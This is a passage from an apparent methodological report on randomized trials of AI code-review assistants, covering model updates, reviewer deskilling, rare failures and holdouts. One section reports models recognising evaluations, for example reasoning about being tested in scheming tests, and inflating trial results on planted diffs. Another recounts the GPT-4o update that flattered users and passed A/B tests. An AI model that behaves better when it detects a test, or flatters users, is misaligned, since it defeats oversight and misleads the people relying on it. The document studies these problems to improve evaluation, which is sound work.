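Li and colleagues show that analysts can learn more from such data by using a queueing model. In the example, both arms wait equally long, but the A/B test still shows that authors with the agent submit 20% more diffs. An analyst can put this figure into the model to predict the wait after a full launch. Li and colleagues' own methods are for small price changes in a queue that customers can decline to join. For long experiments, they prove that one of these methods is always at least as accurate as the standard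 analysis of alternating periods, and they find that it works equally well when the experimenter randomizes individual customers. However, the prediction's accuracy depends on the model, and a model in which reviewers never hurry would overestimate the delay.

Randomizing reviewers, as the company plans, remains the best compromise for measuring how many planted defects they catch. The time guardrail needs separate treatment because reviewers in different arms may still draw diffs from the same queue. The company should record how many diffs arrive each day and how long they wait in every arm, including the arm without help. If waits grow in all arms at once, comparing the arms won't reveal the cause, and the company should test the assistant on whole teams before launching it.

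## What if people and models change during the trial?

Besides ruling out interference, SUTVA requires that the treatment be the same for everyone who gets it. If a tool comes in two versions that work differently, each diff has two possible review times with the tool, and a trial that mixes the versions measures an average:

$$\text{measured effect} = w_1\tau_1 + w_2\tau_2$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the effects of the two versions, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of treated cases that got each one. If the experimenter doesn't know there were two versions, the average looks like the effect of one stable tool.

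### Updates during the trial

Suppose the assistant in the company's oversight trial comments live on every diff. For the first five weeks, it raises the catch rate by 6 percentage points. The provider then updates the model, and for the last four weeks the new version lowers the catch rate by 6 points. The measured effect is 5/9 × 6 − 4/9 × 6, or about +0.7 points. The trial allows a drop of up to 5 points, so the assistant passes, and the company launches the new version, which would have failed if tested alone.

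If the company knows the date of the update, it can analyse the periods before and after it separately. With 1,505 planted defects per arm, the difference between the periods would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a 12-point swing would stand out but a 4-point swing would probably go unnoticed.

The company's plan to store the assistant's comments on planted diffs avoids part of this problem. But reviewers form their habits on real diffs, where the assistant still runs live, so an update could change those habits. If the update also changes the style of the live comments, reviewers may be able to identify the planted diffs by their old-style comments. The company therefore has to keep the live assistant on the same version throughout the trial too.

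The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that providers often change a model, its safety filters or its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a user's request) without announcing it. Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates that reach everyone at once from those that reach only some participants. When everyone gets the update together, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system over a particular period. An uneven update can make the comparison unfair. For example, if engineers update the model behind the always-shown comments a month before the one behind the comments on request, researchers can no longer tell whether a difference between those two arms comes from the display or the model.

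A product's name doesn't reliably identify its version. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so people using one product could get answers from two models. Two days later, the company kept the name but changed how its safeguards on the development of advanced language models behaved, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

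An assistant's behaviour can also vary under one model name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so Williams and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the variation to users' changing requests alone. If the system prompt changes during a trial and the change isn't recorded, participants will have used different versions of the assistant without the experimenter knowing.

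A new version of the model may also come out before the analysis is finished. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and, in November 2026, Fable 5.2, an average of about eleven weeks per version. Both successors were already out when METR published its pilot with Fable 5 on 30 November. The company's nine-week trial would just fit into eleven weeks if it began on release day, but with only 300 reviewers per arm it would need 16 weeks, which is too long. Repeating a trial with a new model requires new participants, yet one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that peer reviewers ask why a study didn't try some other model, as if the study were a benchmark that could simply be rerun.

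### A fixed version or an update policy?

The obvious remedy is to use the same version of the AI throughout the trial, and medical researchers already have rules for reporting the version. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends naming it before the trial begins. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends reporting afterwards whether it changed, and if so, how and why.

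*The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness*, a trial protocol for a chatbot that coaches people on exercise, fixes the language model, the recommendation algorithms and the prompt. The app around them can still receive updates, which the manufacturer's engineers log. The protocol also allows minor changes to how the app presents data to the model, on the assumption that the advice will stay the same in substance. That assumption needs checking, because a language model's answer can depend on how its input is arranged. The researchers could run the same participants' data through the old and new formats and compare the advice.

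A trial that fixes the model version gives a clear result, but the system it tested may be obsolete by the time anyone reads it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. One researcher in the interviews complained that people confuse two questions: how well people perform with today's AI, and how well they would perform a few years after a launch, once they had become much better at using it. A trial with a fixed version addresses only the first.

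The alternative is to define the treatment as access to whatever version the provider currently offers, so that the trial tests an update policy. In the example above, +0.7 points is then the correct answer for those nine weeks, but the company would learn little from it about the tenth week, when reviewers have only the harmful version. A result about an update policy applies to the future only if later updates have effects similar to those in the trial, which nobody can know in advance.

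Clinical researchers have designs that fall between these two. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes adaptive platform trials, in which a single protocol covers a series of treatments. Researchers add new versions of an AI system as arms and drop old ones, under rules set beforehand, so each result belongs to a known version. However, each version needs its own sample. For the company, that means another 1,505 planted defects, or more after allowing for similarity among results from the same reviewer.

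Some adaptive trials retrain the algorithm partway through. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the updated algorithm could endanger patients before anyone has validated it. The FDA addresses this risk for medical devices with a Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which the manufacturer describes its planned changes before making them.

The company could combine these ideas by fixing the version for the main trial and allowing later updates only if the new version still flags at least 70% of a standard set of planted defects. This check would detect a worse assistant but not a change in the reviewers. Suppose a new version flags 80% of defects, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 10% of the defects it misses, down from 40%. They still catch 95% of the flagged ones, so the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% =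 78%, slightly below the 78.5% they reached with the old version. The update passes the check even though reviewers have almost stopped looking for defects themselves. A new model, unlike a minor fix, should therefore go through a trial with reviewers.

Comparing each new version only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. If every update lowers the catch rate by 2 points, each version is within a 5-point margin of the one before, but five updates lower the rate from 60% to 50%. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about a similar "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually moving reference point hides a large total change. Comparing every version with the same reference, such as reviewers without help, would reveal the decline.

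### Novelty and practice

Even with a fixed model, reviewers change between the first week and the ninth. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices may gain little from an AI tool but succeed with it after six months of learning about the technology.

Suppose the assistant lengthens reviews by 10% in the first week, and practice reduces this effect by 1.5 percentage points a week. By the ninth week, reviews are 2% shorter than without the assistant. A two-week trial would find an average slowdown of about 9%, and a nine-week trial would find one of 4%. Both averages are correct for their periods, but neither estimates the assistant's effect on reviewers who already know the tool.

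Novelty can push the catch rate the other way. Reviewers may examine the assistant's comments closely while it is new and skim them once it has become routine. Reviews would then get faster partly because reviewers check less. The company should report review time and the catch rate week by week as well as on average. (A slow loss of skill would take longer to appear than nine weeks.)

A staggered start, like the one Wang and Baiocchi propose, can separate the effect of practice from that of a model update in the fifth week, which weekly results alone can't do. Suppose half of the reviewers with the assistant start in week one and the rest in week five. In week six, the company can compare people in their sixth week of use with people in their second. Both groups have the same model and review the same week's code, so a systematic difference between them suggests an effect of experience.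 The design is more expensive because the late starters contribute fewer weeks of data.

Expectations are harder to remove, because researchers usually can't hide from participants whether they have the AI. Paskov and colleagues say researchers must decide whether to treat the resulting change in behaviour as a distortion or as part of realistic use. It is part of realistic use if the trial informs a launch decision, since reviewers will also know about the assistant after the launch, but it is a distortion if the trial is meant to support a claim about what a model can do. Researchers who compare two versions of a model have an easier task, because they can often hide which version each person has.

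### Reviewers who go without

The control group can react to the trial too. Some participants without the new tool try harder to prove they don't need it (compensatory rivalry), while others feel passed over and put in less effort (resentful demoralization). Many of METR's developers reacted more strongly and refused to work without AI.

Either reaction could reverse the company's decision. Suppose the assistant is harmless and reviewers would normally catch 60% of defects with or without it. If those without it try harder and catch 65%, the assistant seems to lower the catch rate by 5 points and fails. Now suppose the assistant is harmful and lowers the catch rate from 60% to 52%. If the reviewers without it get discouraged and catch only 53%, the measured drop is 1 point and the assistant passes.

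A larger sample wouldn't correct either mistake. The company could plant some defects before telling reviewers which arm they are in, then see whether the catch rate in the no-help arm jumps or drops after the announcement. Promising everyone access at the end might reduce resentment. Paying for each catch could keep effort up in all arms, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. But if the company doesn't normally pay reviewers by the defect, they would no longer be doing their ordinary job.

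People with an AI tool may also choose work that suits it. In METR's second trial, developers held back tasks before the coin flip. Here the problem arises after assignment, if reviewers can pick diffs from a shared queue. Suppose half the diffs are easy and take 20 minutes, half are hard and take 60, and the assistant has no effect on either time. Reviewers with the assistant prefer easy diffs, where its comments are most useful, so easy diffs make up 70% of their reviews and 30% of the reviews by an equally large group without it. The average review then takes 32 minutes with the assistant and 48 without, so the assistant seems to save a third of the time. The company can prevent this by having software assign the diffs. The main outcome is unaffected either way, because the experimenter decides who gets each planted diff.

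### When reviewing changes everywhere

Habits can also shift across a whole profession during a study. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software repositories before and after AI agents began contributing code. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Someone making only a before-and-after comparison would have concluded that the agents had made reviewers complacent, as the study's theory predicted.

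But Awan also had a comparison group of 228 developers from repositories without agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Invented approval rates show how this difference-in-differences comparison works:

| Repositories | Approved before | Approved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With agents | 80% | 88% | +8 points |
| Without agents | 78% | 86% | +8 points |
| Difference | | | 0 points |

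The before-and-after comparison attributes all 8 points to the agents, and the difference-in-differences comparison attributes none.

Not every change disappeared in this way. Agent use was associated with 76.8% longer pull request descriptions, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Coding effort stayed stable. Awan concludes that developers do not slacken when they work with agents.

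The study is less reassuring about oversight than that sounds. Developers may use AI privately in repositories without agent activity, so AI could have caused part of the general trend towards permissive reviews. Developers were also not randomly assigned to agents, and a more permissive review does not necessarily miss more defects. The result also differs from Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer at firms that adopted agents. Awan's comparison does show that the change in reviews is not evidence against agents when it also happens without them.

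Meta's rollouts of its own models had no control group, so such a shift could have hidden a slowdown or produced a false one. A general trend largely cancels out within a randomized trial, but not when comparing trials from different years. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models.

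### How often models recognize a test

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking models directly, reading their written reasoning, or looking for signs of it in their internal calculations.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests (413) and real use (333). They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

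Li and colleagues also cite earlier measurements by Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions differed. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, so a model's score depends partly on which models' conversations the researchers collected.

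Models sometimes mention being tested without prompting. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs testing for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Anthropic reported that the share of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

Signs that a model recognizes a test can also appear in its internal states when its text contains none. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only the models' internal states could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

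Williams and colleagues compared tests of one model, GPT-5.2, with its real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model labelled each transcript as a test or real use. A monitor checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
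|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a newly generated last reply | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% |

The labels probably overstate how often the model recognizes a test on its own, because the question brings up the possibility. Li and colleagues treat such answers as an upper bound and spontaneous remarks as a lower bound, since a model can recognize a test without saying so. For the scheming tests, the range is about 27% to nearly 100%, too wide to use for correcting a result. Still, when asked, GPT-5.2 could tell these tests from ordinary use almost perfectly.

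### Why randomizing reviewers doesn't remove the bias

If an AI behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the trial contains a hidden second version of the treatment. Suppose the assistant normally flags 70% of serious defects but flags 85% in diffs that it recognizes as planted. If reviewers still catch 95% of flagged defects and 40% of the others, the true catch rate is 78.5%. In the trial it is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 40%, or about 87%. Reviewers catch 60% without help, so the measured gain is about 27 points, while the real gain is 18.5.

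The trial assigns the assistant to reviewers at random, so the groups of reviewers are comparable. But the reviewers who get it see its comments on planted diffs, not what it would have written about the same defects in ordinary work. Recruiting ten times as many reviewers would narrow the confidence interval without reducing this bias. The bias could also make the assistant look less helpful than it is in ordinary work, if it put less effort into diffs that it took to be artificial.

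Running the trial inside ordinary work should reduce the bias, because most of what the AI sees is real. A result from Williams and colleagues supports this. When they regenerated only the last reply in real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled the conversations as tests about as rarely as it did unaltered ones. But the conversations came from ChatGPT and the sample excluded OpenAI's coding product, so the result may not apply to code review.

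Conspicuous planted defects can bring the problem back. GPT-5.2's judgements relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and a defect that an engineer types into agent-written code may differ in style from the lines around it. This is another reason to plant the agent's own past mistakes. The company should check how well they blend in before relying on the results.

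Williams and colleagues have a suitable method. They showed a model pairs of coding sessions, one real and one partly simulated, and asked which was real. At first the model picked the simulated session in only 11.6% of pairs. After they made the simulation more realistic, for instance by giving it access to the original code, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the same way, the company could show pairs of diffs, one planted and one real, to the assistant's model. Both should contain a serious defect, and the real one should come from code that later caused an incident. Otherwise the model could pick out the planted diff just by finding the bug, which is the assistant's job.

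## What does a trial of a few weeks miss?

Meta's two trials of AI patches lasted about five and four weeks, long enough to detect a common effect that starts immediately, such as reviewers pausing to read every patch. Other harms take months to develop, or affect so few cases that a trial of this size will probably contain none. A trial of any length will also miss a harm that none of its metrics measure.

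### Effects that grow over time

For most software changes, early results are a fair guide to later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

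Even two months can be too short. Facebook once took a random group of users and switched off some of the ranking rules that limit clickbait and other low-quality content. The group was more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that showing more clickbait was good for the company.

Effects change in size more often than in direction. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social network's ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If $E$ is the eventual effect and $h$ the time it takes to reach half of it, a simple model of the effect after time $t$ is

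$$E(t) = E\,\bigl(1 - 2^{-t/h}\bigr)$$

If an effect builds up with a half-life of 30 days, it reaches 55% of its final size by the end of a five-week trial and averages 31% over the trial. With a half-life of six months, the figures are 13% and 6%. The half-life for a loss of reviewing skill is unknown.

### Do experts lose skill when they work with AI?

Experts who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. This would weaken oversight, because a reviewer's own skill matters most for the errors the AI misses. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of this loss of skill among clinicians in only one study, on colonoscopy.

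In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In the three months before, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

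The comparison that suggests a loss of skill is between two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to them, even though the centres switched the AI on or off by date as part of a randomized trial. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas just because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

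Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

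If the loss is real, it also affects how to read trials in which the same people work both with and without AI. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. The rate with AI was about 3 points higher than the rate without it, but about 3 points lower than the rate before anyone had AI. Neither difference is statistically significant, but together they illustrate how a trial could show a benefit from AI when AI is only making up for a loss it caused.

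A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The interval for the before-and-after comparison narrowly excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, but it includes a drop to about 23%. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after figures were almost the same once adjusted for differences between patients.

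The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held up. The letter raises a different worry. Doctors in the study found large adenomas and invasive cancers less often when they used AI, which may have drawn their attention to trivial growths. However, the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI. Experienced doctors using AI are unlikely to have missed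 over half of all cancers, so the patients in the two groups probably differed.

On this evidence, a temporary change of habits is more plausible than a lasting loss of skill. The company in the earlier example could test for both by switching the assistant off for everyone at the end of its nine-week oversight trial and continuing to plant defects for two more weeks. Because the assistant was assigned at random, a lower catch rate among reviewers who had used it would be much better evidence than a comparison of two periods. Two weeks would supply about 330 defects per arm, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 11 percentage points. A second test a few months later would show whether the reviewers had recovered.

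### Learning with an AI assistant

AI may also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. They randomly gave half of the developers an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. After at most 35 minutes of work, everyone took a quiz without AI.

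The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also puts the gap at 17%, but its published difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect size and p-value imply a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's work.

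Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Seven developers who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who let it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose how to use the assistant, the high scorers may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

The result may not apply to experts who review code they know well. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which is probably how they learned. Experts already have that knowledge and would have to forget it to score worse, which may take far longer than 35 minutes. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it did not measure what either group remembered a month later.

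Experience alone doesn't protect people who are learning something new. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Expert reviewers also have to learn new libraries, and agents may add these to the code faster than reviewers can study them.

The effect on learning also depends on the assistant's role. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication themselves, with the AI only assessing and guiding them, improved by almost a full standard deviation. An assistant that comments after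 the reviewer has finished may therefore harm learning less than one that comments first.

### Holdouts

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a feature for months or years after everyone else has it. Facebook kept some users without advertisements for nine years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes a 2022 survey that measured how much users valued Facebook. It covered 53,166 users, including 13,449 from the group without ads. A survey of current users leaves out people who have quit, so if ads had driven away the users who disliked them most, the responses of those who remained would make ads look harmless. Users in the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.

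Google's work on advertising is an older example of why companies run such long experiments. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how users' willingness to interact with search ads changes with experience, calling a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness". Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but users who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them all. Sigerson and colleagues report that these learned effects grew steeply at first and then levelled off, though on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks. Google eventually halved the number of ads in its mobile search traffic. Code reviewers could similarly learn to ignore an assistant's comments, or to assume that code is sound when the assistant doesn't comment on it.

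It would be hard to withhold AI from experts for a year. Many of METR's developers refused to work without AI on even half of their tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the session lasted little more than an hour. The AI would also change during the trial. With a new version about every eleven weeks, as with Claude Fable 5 and its successors, a year-long trial would compare no AI with four or five successive models.

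Withholding one tool is easier than withholding all AI. The company could launch its review assistant but keep 45 of its 900 reviewers without it for a year. At the planned rate of planting, each reviewer would see about 29 planted defects in that time. If results from the same reviewer are as similar as assumed earlier (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in the catch rate, but it could miss a smaller decline.

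### Predicting long-term effects from short-term ones

Companies that can't wait a year try to predict the long-term result from measurements they already have. A short-term measure used this way is called a surrogate. The simplest is the early effect on the same metric. Statisticians can also combine several measures into a surrogate index, which predicts the later outcome using a formula fitted to past data.

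*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind the index. The surrogacy assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. If $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the short-term measures and $Y$ the long-term outcome, then $Y$ must be independent of $T$ once $S$ is known:

$$Y \perp T \mid S$$

The comparability assumption is that $S$ predicts $Y$ in the new experiment just as it did in the past data.

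An AI assistant could easily violate both assumptions. Suppose past records show that reviewers whose catch rate is 10 percentage points higher today also have a rate 8 points higher a year later, because they are more skilled. The assistant raises the catch rate from 60% to 78.5%, so the formula predicts a rate about 15 points higher next year. But the assistant didn't make anyone more skilled, so the true change in how well reviewers do without it could be zero or negative. The records also come from a time when people wrote most of the code, so the relationship between skill and later results may have changed.

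Sigerson and colleagues report that the early effect on a metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term effect on that metric, but that it can predict poorly after a radical change to a product. Formulas fitted to ordinary records have also performed poorly. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, many such formulas gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. Formulas learned from past experiments are more trustworthy, but they require many long experiments, which few platforms have run and a company testing its first review assistant has not.

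### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose an AI system causes a serious failure in a proportion $p$ of cases, independently of each other. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at the 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This "rule of three" means it takes 300,000 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A single failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$, so showing the same thing takes about 470,000 cases.

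Meta's trials were far smaller. Judging by the p-value for acceptance rates, authors in each treatment group applied roughly 700 AI patches. Even if none had caused an incident, the data would only have shown that the incident rate was below about 1 in 230. Meta's 2022 trial of reviewer recommendations had 82,000 diffs, and if none had failed, the data would have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 in 27,000.

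Comparing two groups takes even more data, because some failures also occur without AI. For rare events, the number of cases needed in each arm for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_0 + p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates without and with AI. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, each arm needs about 2.35 million cases. The last column of the table shows how long the invented company, with 10,000 agent-written diffs a week, would need to fill both arms.

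| Failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule out a higher rate | Cases per arm to detect a doubling | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 | about 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 | about 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 | about 11 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million | about 9 years |

Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of diffs every day, according to Maddila and colleagues. At 50,000 a day, Meta could fill both arms of the largest trial in the table in about three months, but it would also have to trace each incident back to the diff that caused it.

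Rare failures can outweigh common benefits. Suppose that for every 100,000 diffs, an assistant prevents ten minor incidents costing $10,000 each and causes one disaster costing $10 million. It saves $100,000 and loses $10 million. A trial with 20,000 diffs in the treatment arm has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the assistant will look beneficial.

### Why planting more defects doesn't solve this

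Planting defects lets a company study rare errors without waiting for them to occur. If a dangerous defect occurs in 1 diff in 100,000 and reviewers miss 40% of such defects, then 4 in a million diffs will contain one that reviewers miss. The company can estimate the 40% from a few hundred planted copies. This only works if reviewers miss planted defects as often as they would miss the same defects in ordinary work.

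Research on visual search suggests that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a target, people missed about 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%. Later experiments found the same tendency in newly trained airport baggage screeners. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there and more reluctant to report a target. Signal detection theory describes this reluctance as a higher threshold for reporting, which can rise even if people can still tell a weapon from a harmless object.

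Code reviewers may also give up sooner when they almost never see a serious defect, although their task differs from visual search. In the company's ordinary work, 2% of agent-written diffs have a serious defect, and planting a defect in one review out of 20 raises that share to about 7%. If reviewers do give up sooner when defects are rarer, the trial would overstate the catch rate in every arm. It could also get the difference between the arms wrong. The assistant might help more when defects are rare, because boredom doesn't affect it, or it might help less, because reviewers stop reading its comments after weeks without a useful one.

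The company could plant fewer defects, but the trial would then need many more reviews. With one planted defect in 200 reviews, collecting 1,505 defects takes about 300,000 reviews per arm, so the 300 reviewers in each arm would need 91 weeks instead of nine. A quicker compromise is to plant one defect in 20 reviews for some reviewers and one in 100 for others. If the catch rate falls as defects become rarer, the company knows that its main estimate is too high, but it would still have to guess how much further the catch rate falls for a defect that occurs once in 100,000 diffs.

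Planting also covers only the failures that someone has thought of.

### When users liked a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

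Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company's A/B tests record whether users click thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. The results seemed to show that users liked the new model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off and had concerns about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model.

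The launch began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. People tend to like agreement, so a sycophantic model can earn more approval through the same behaviour that makes it harmful. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. This made the A/B test a poor independent check, because it relied partly on a measure the model had been trained to raise.

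According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. The company now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. That is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If this happened often, stopping whenever testers object would also block many good updates.

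A review assistant could pass a trial in the same way. Reviewers might prefer an assistant that agrees with their first impression, and they would review diffs faster as a result. Satisfaction and all three of Meta's time metrics would improve, but more defects would get through.

### What can supplement a trial

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) discuss how to combine experiments with other evidence in *From More to Better*. Most of them run experiments at technology companies, including Netflix, Spotify, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others work at universities. They describe an "evidence ladder" in which simulations and offline tests screen ideas, live experiments test the promising ones, and long holdouts measure effects that accumulate. Not every decision needs the whole ladder, and they recommend checking whether each kind of evidence suits its intended use.

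In a staged release, a company gives a new assistant to 5% of its reviewers, then 25%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a common failure and leaves time to withdraw the tool. It does little to reveal rare failures early, because the first stages are small. If the company reviews 10,000 diffs a week, the 5% stage covers 500, and a failure that affects 1 diff in 100,000 would appear on average once every 200 weeks. A staged release would also miss a slow loss of skill among reviewers unless the stages lasted for months.

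Before the first stage, engineers can run the new model on real diffs without showing anyone its output, which Chou and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The engineers can then compare its comments with the current model's on the same code. This test doesn't risk harming reviewers' work, but it can't show how they would react to the comments.

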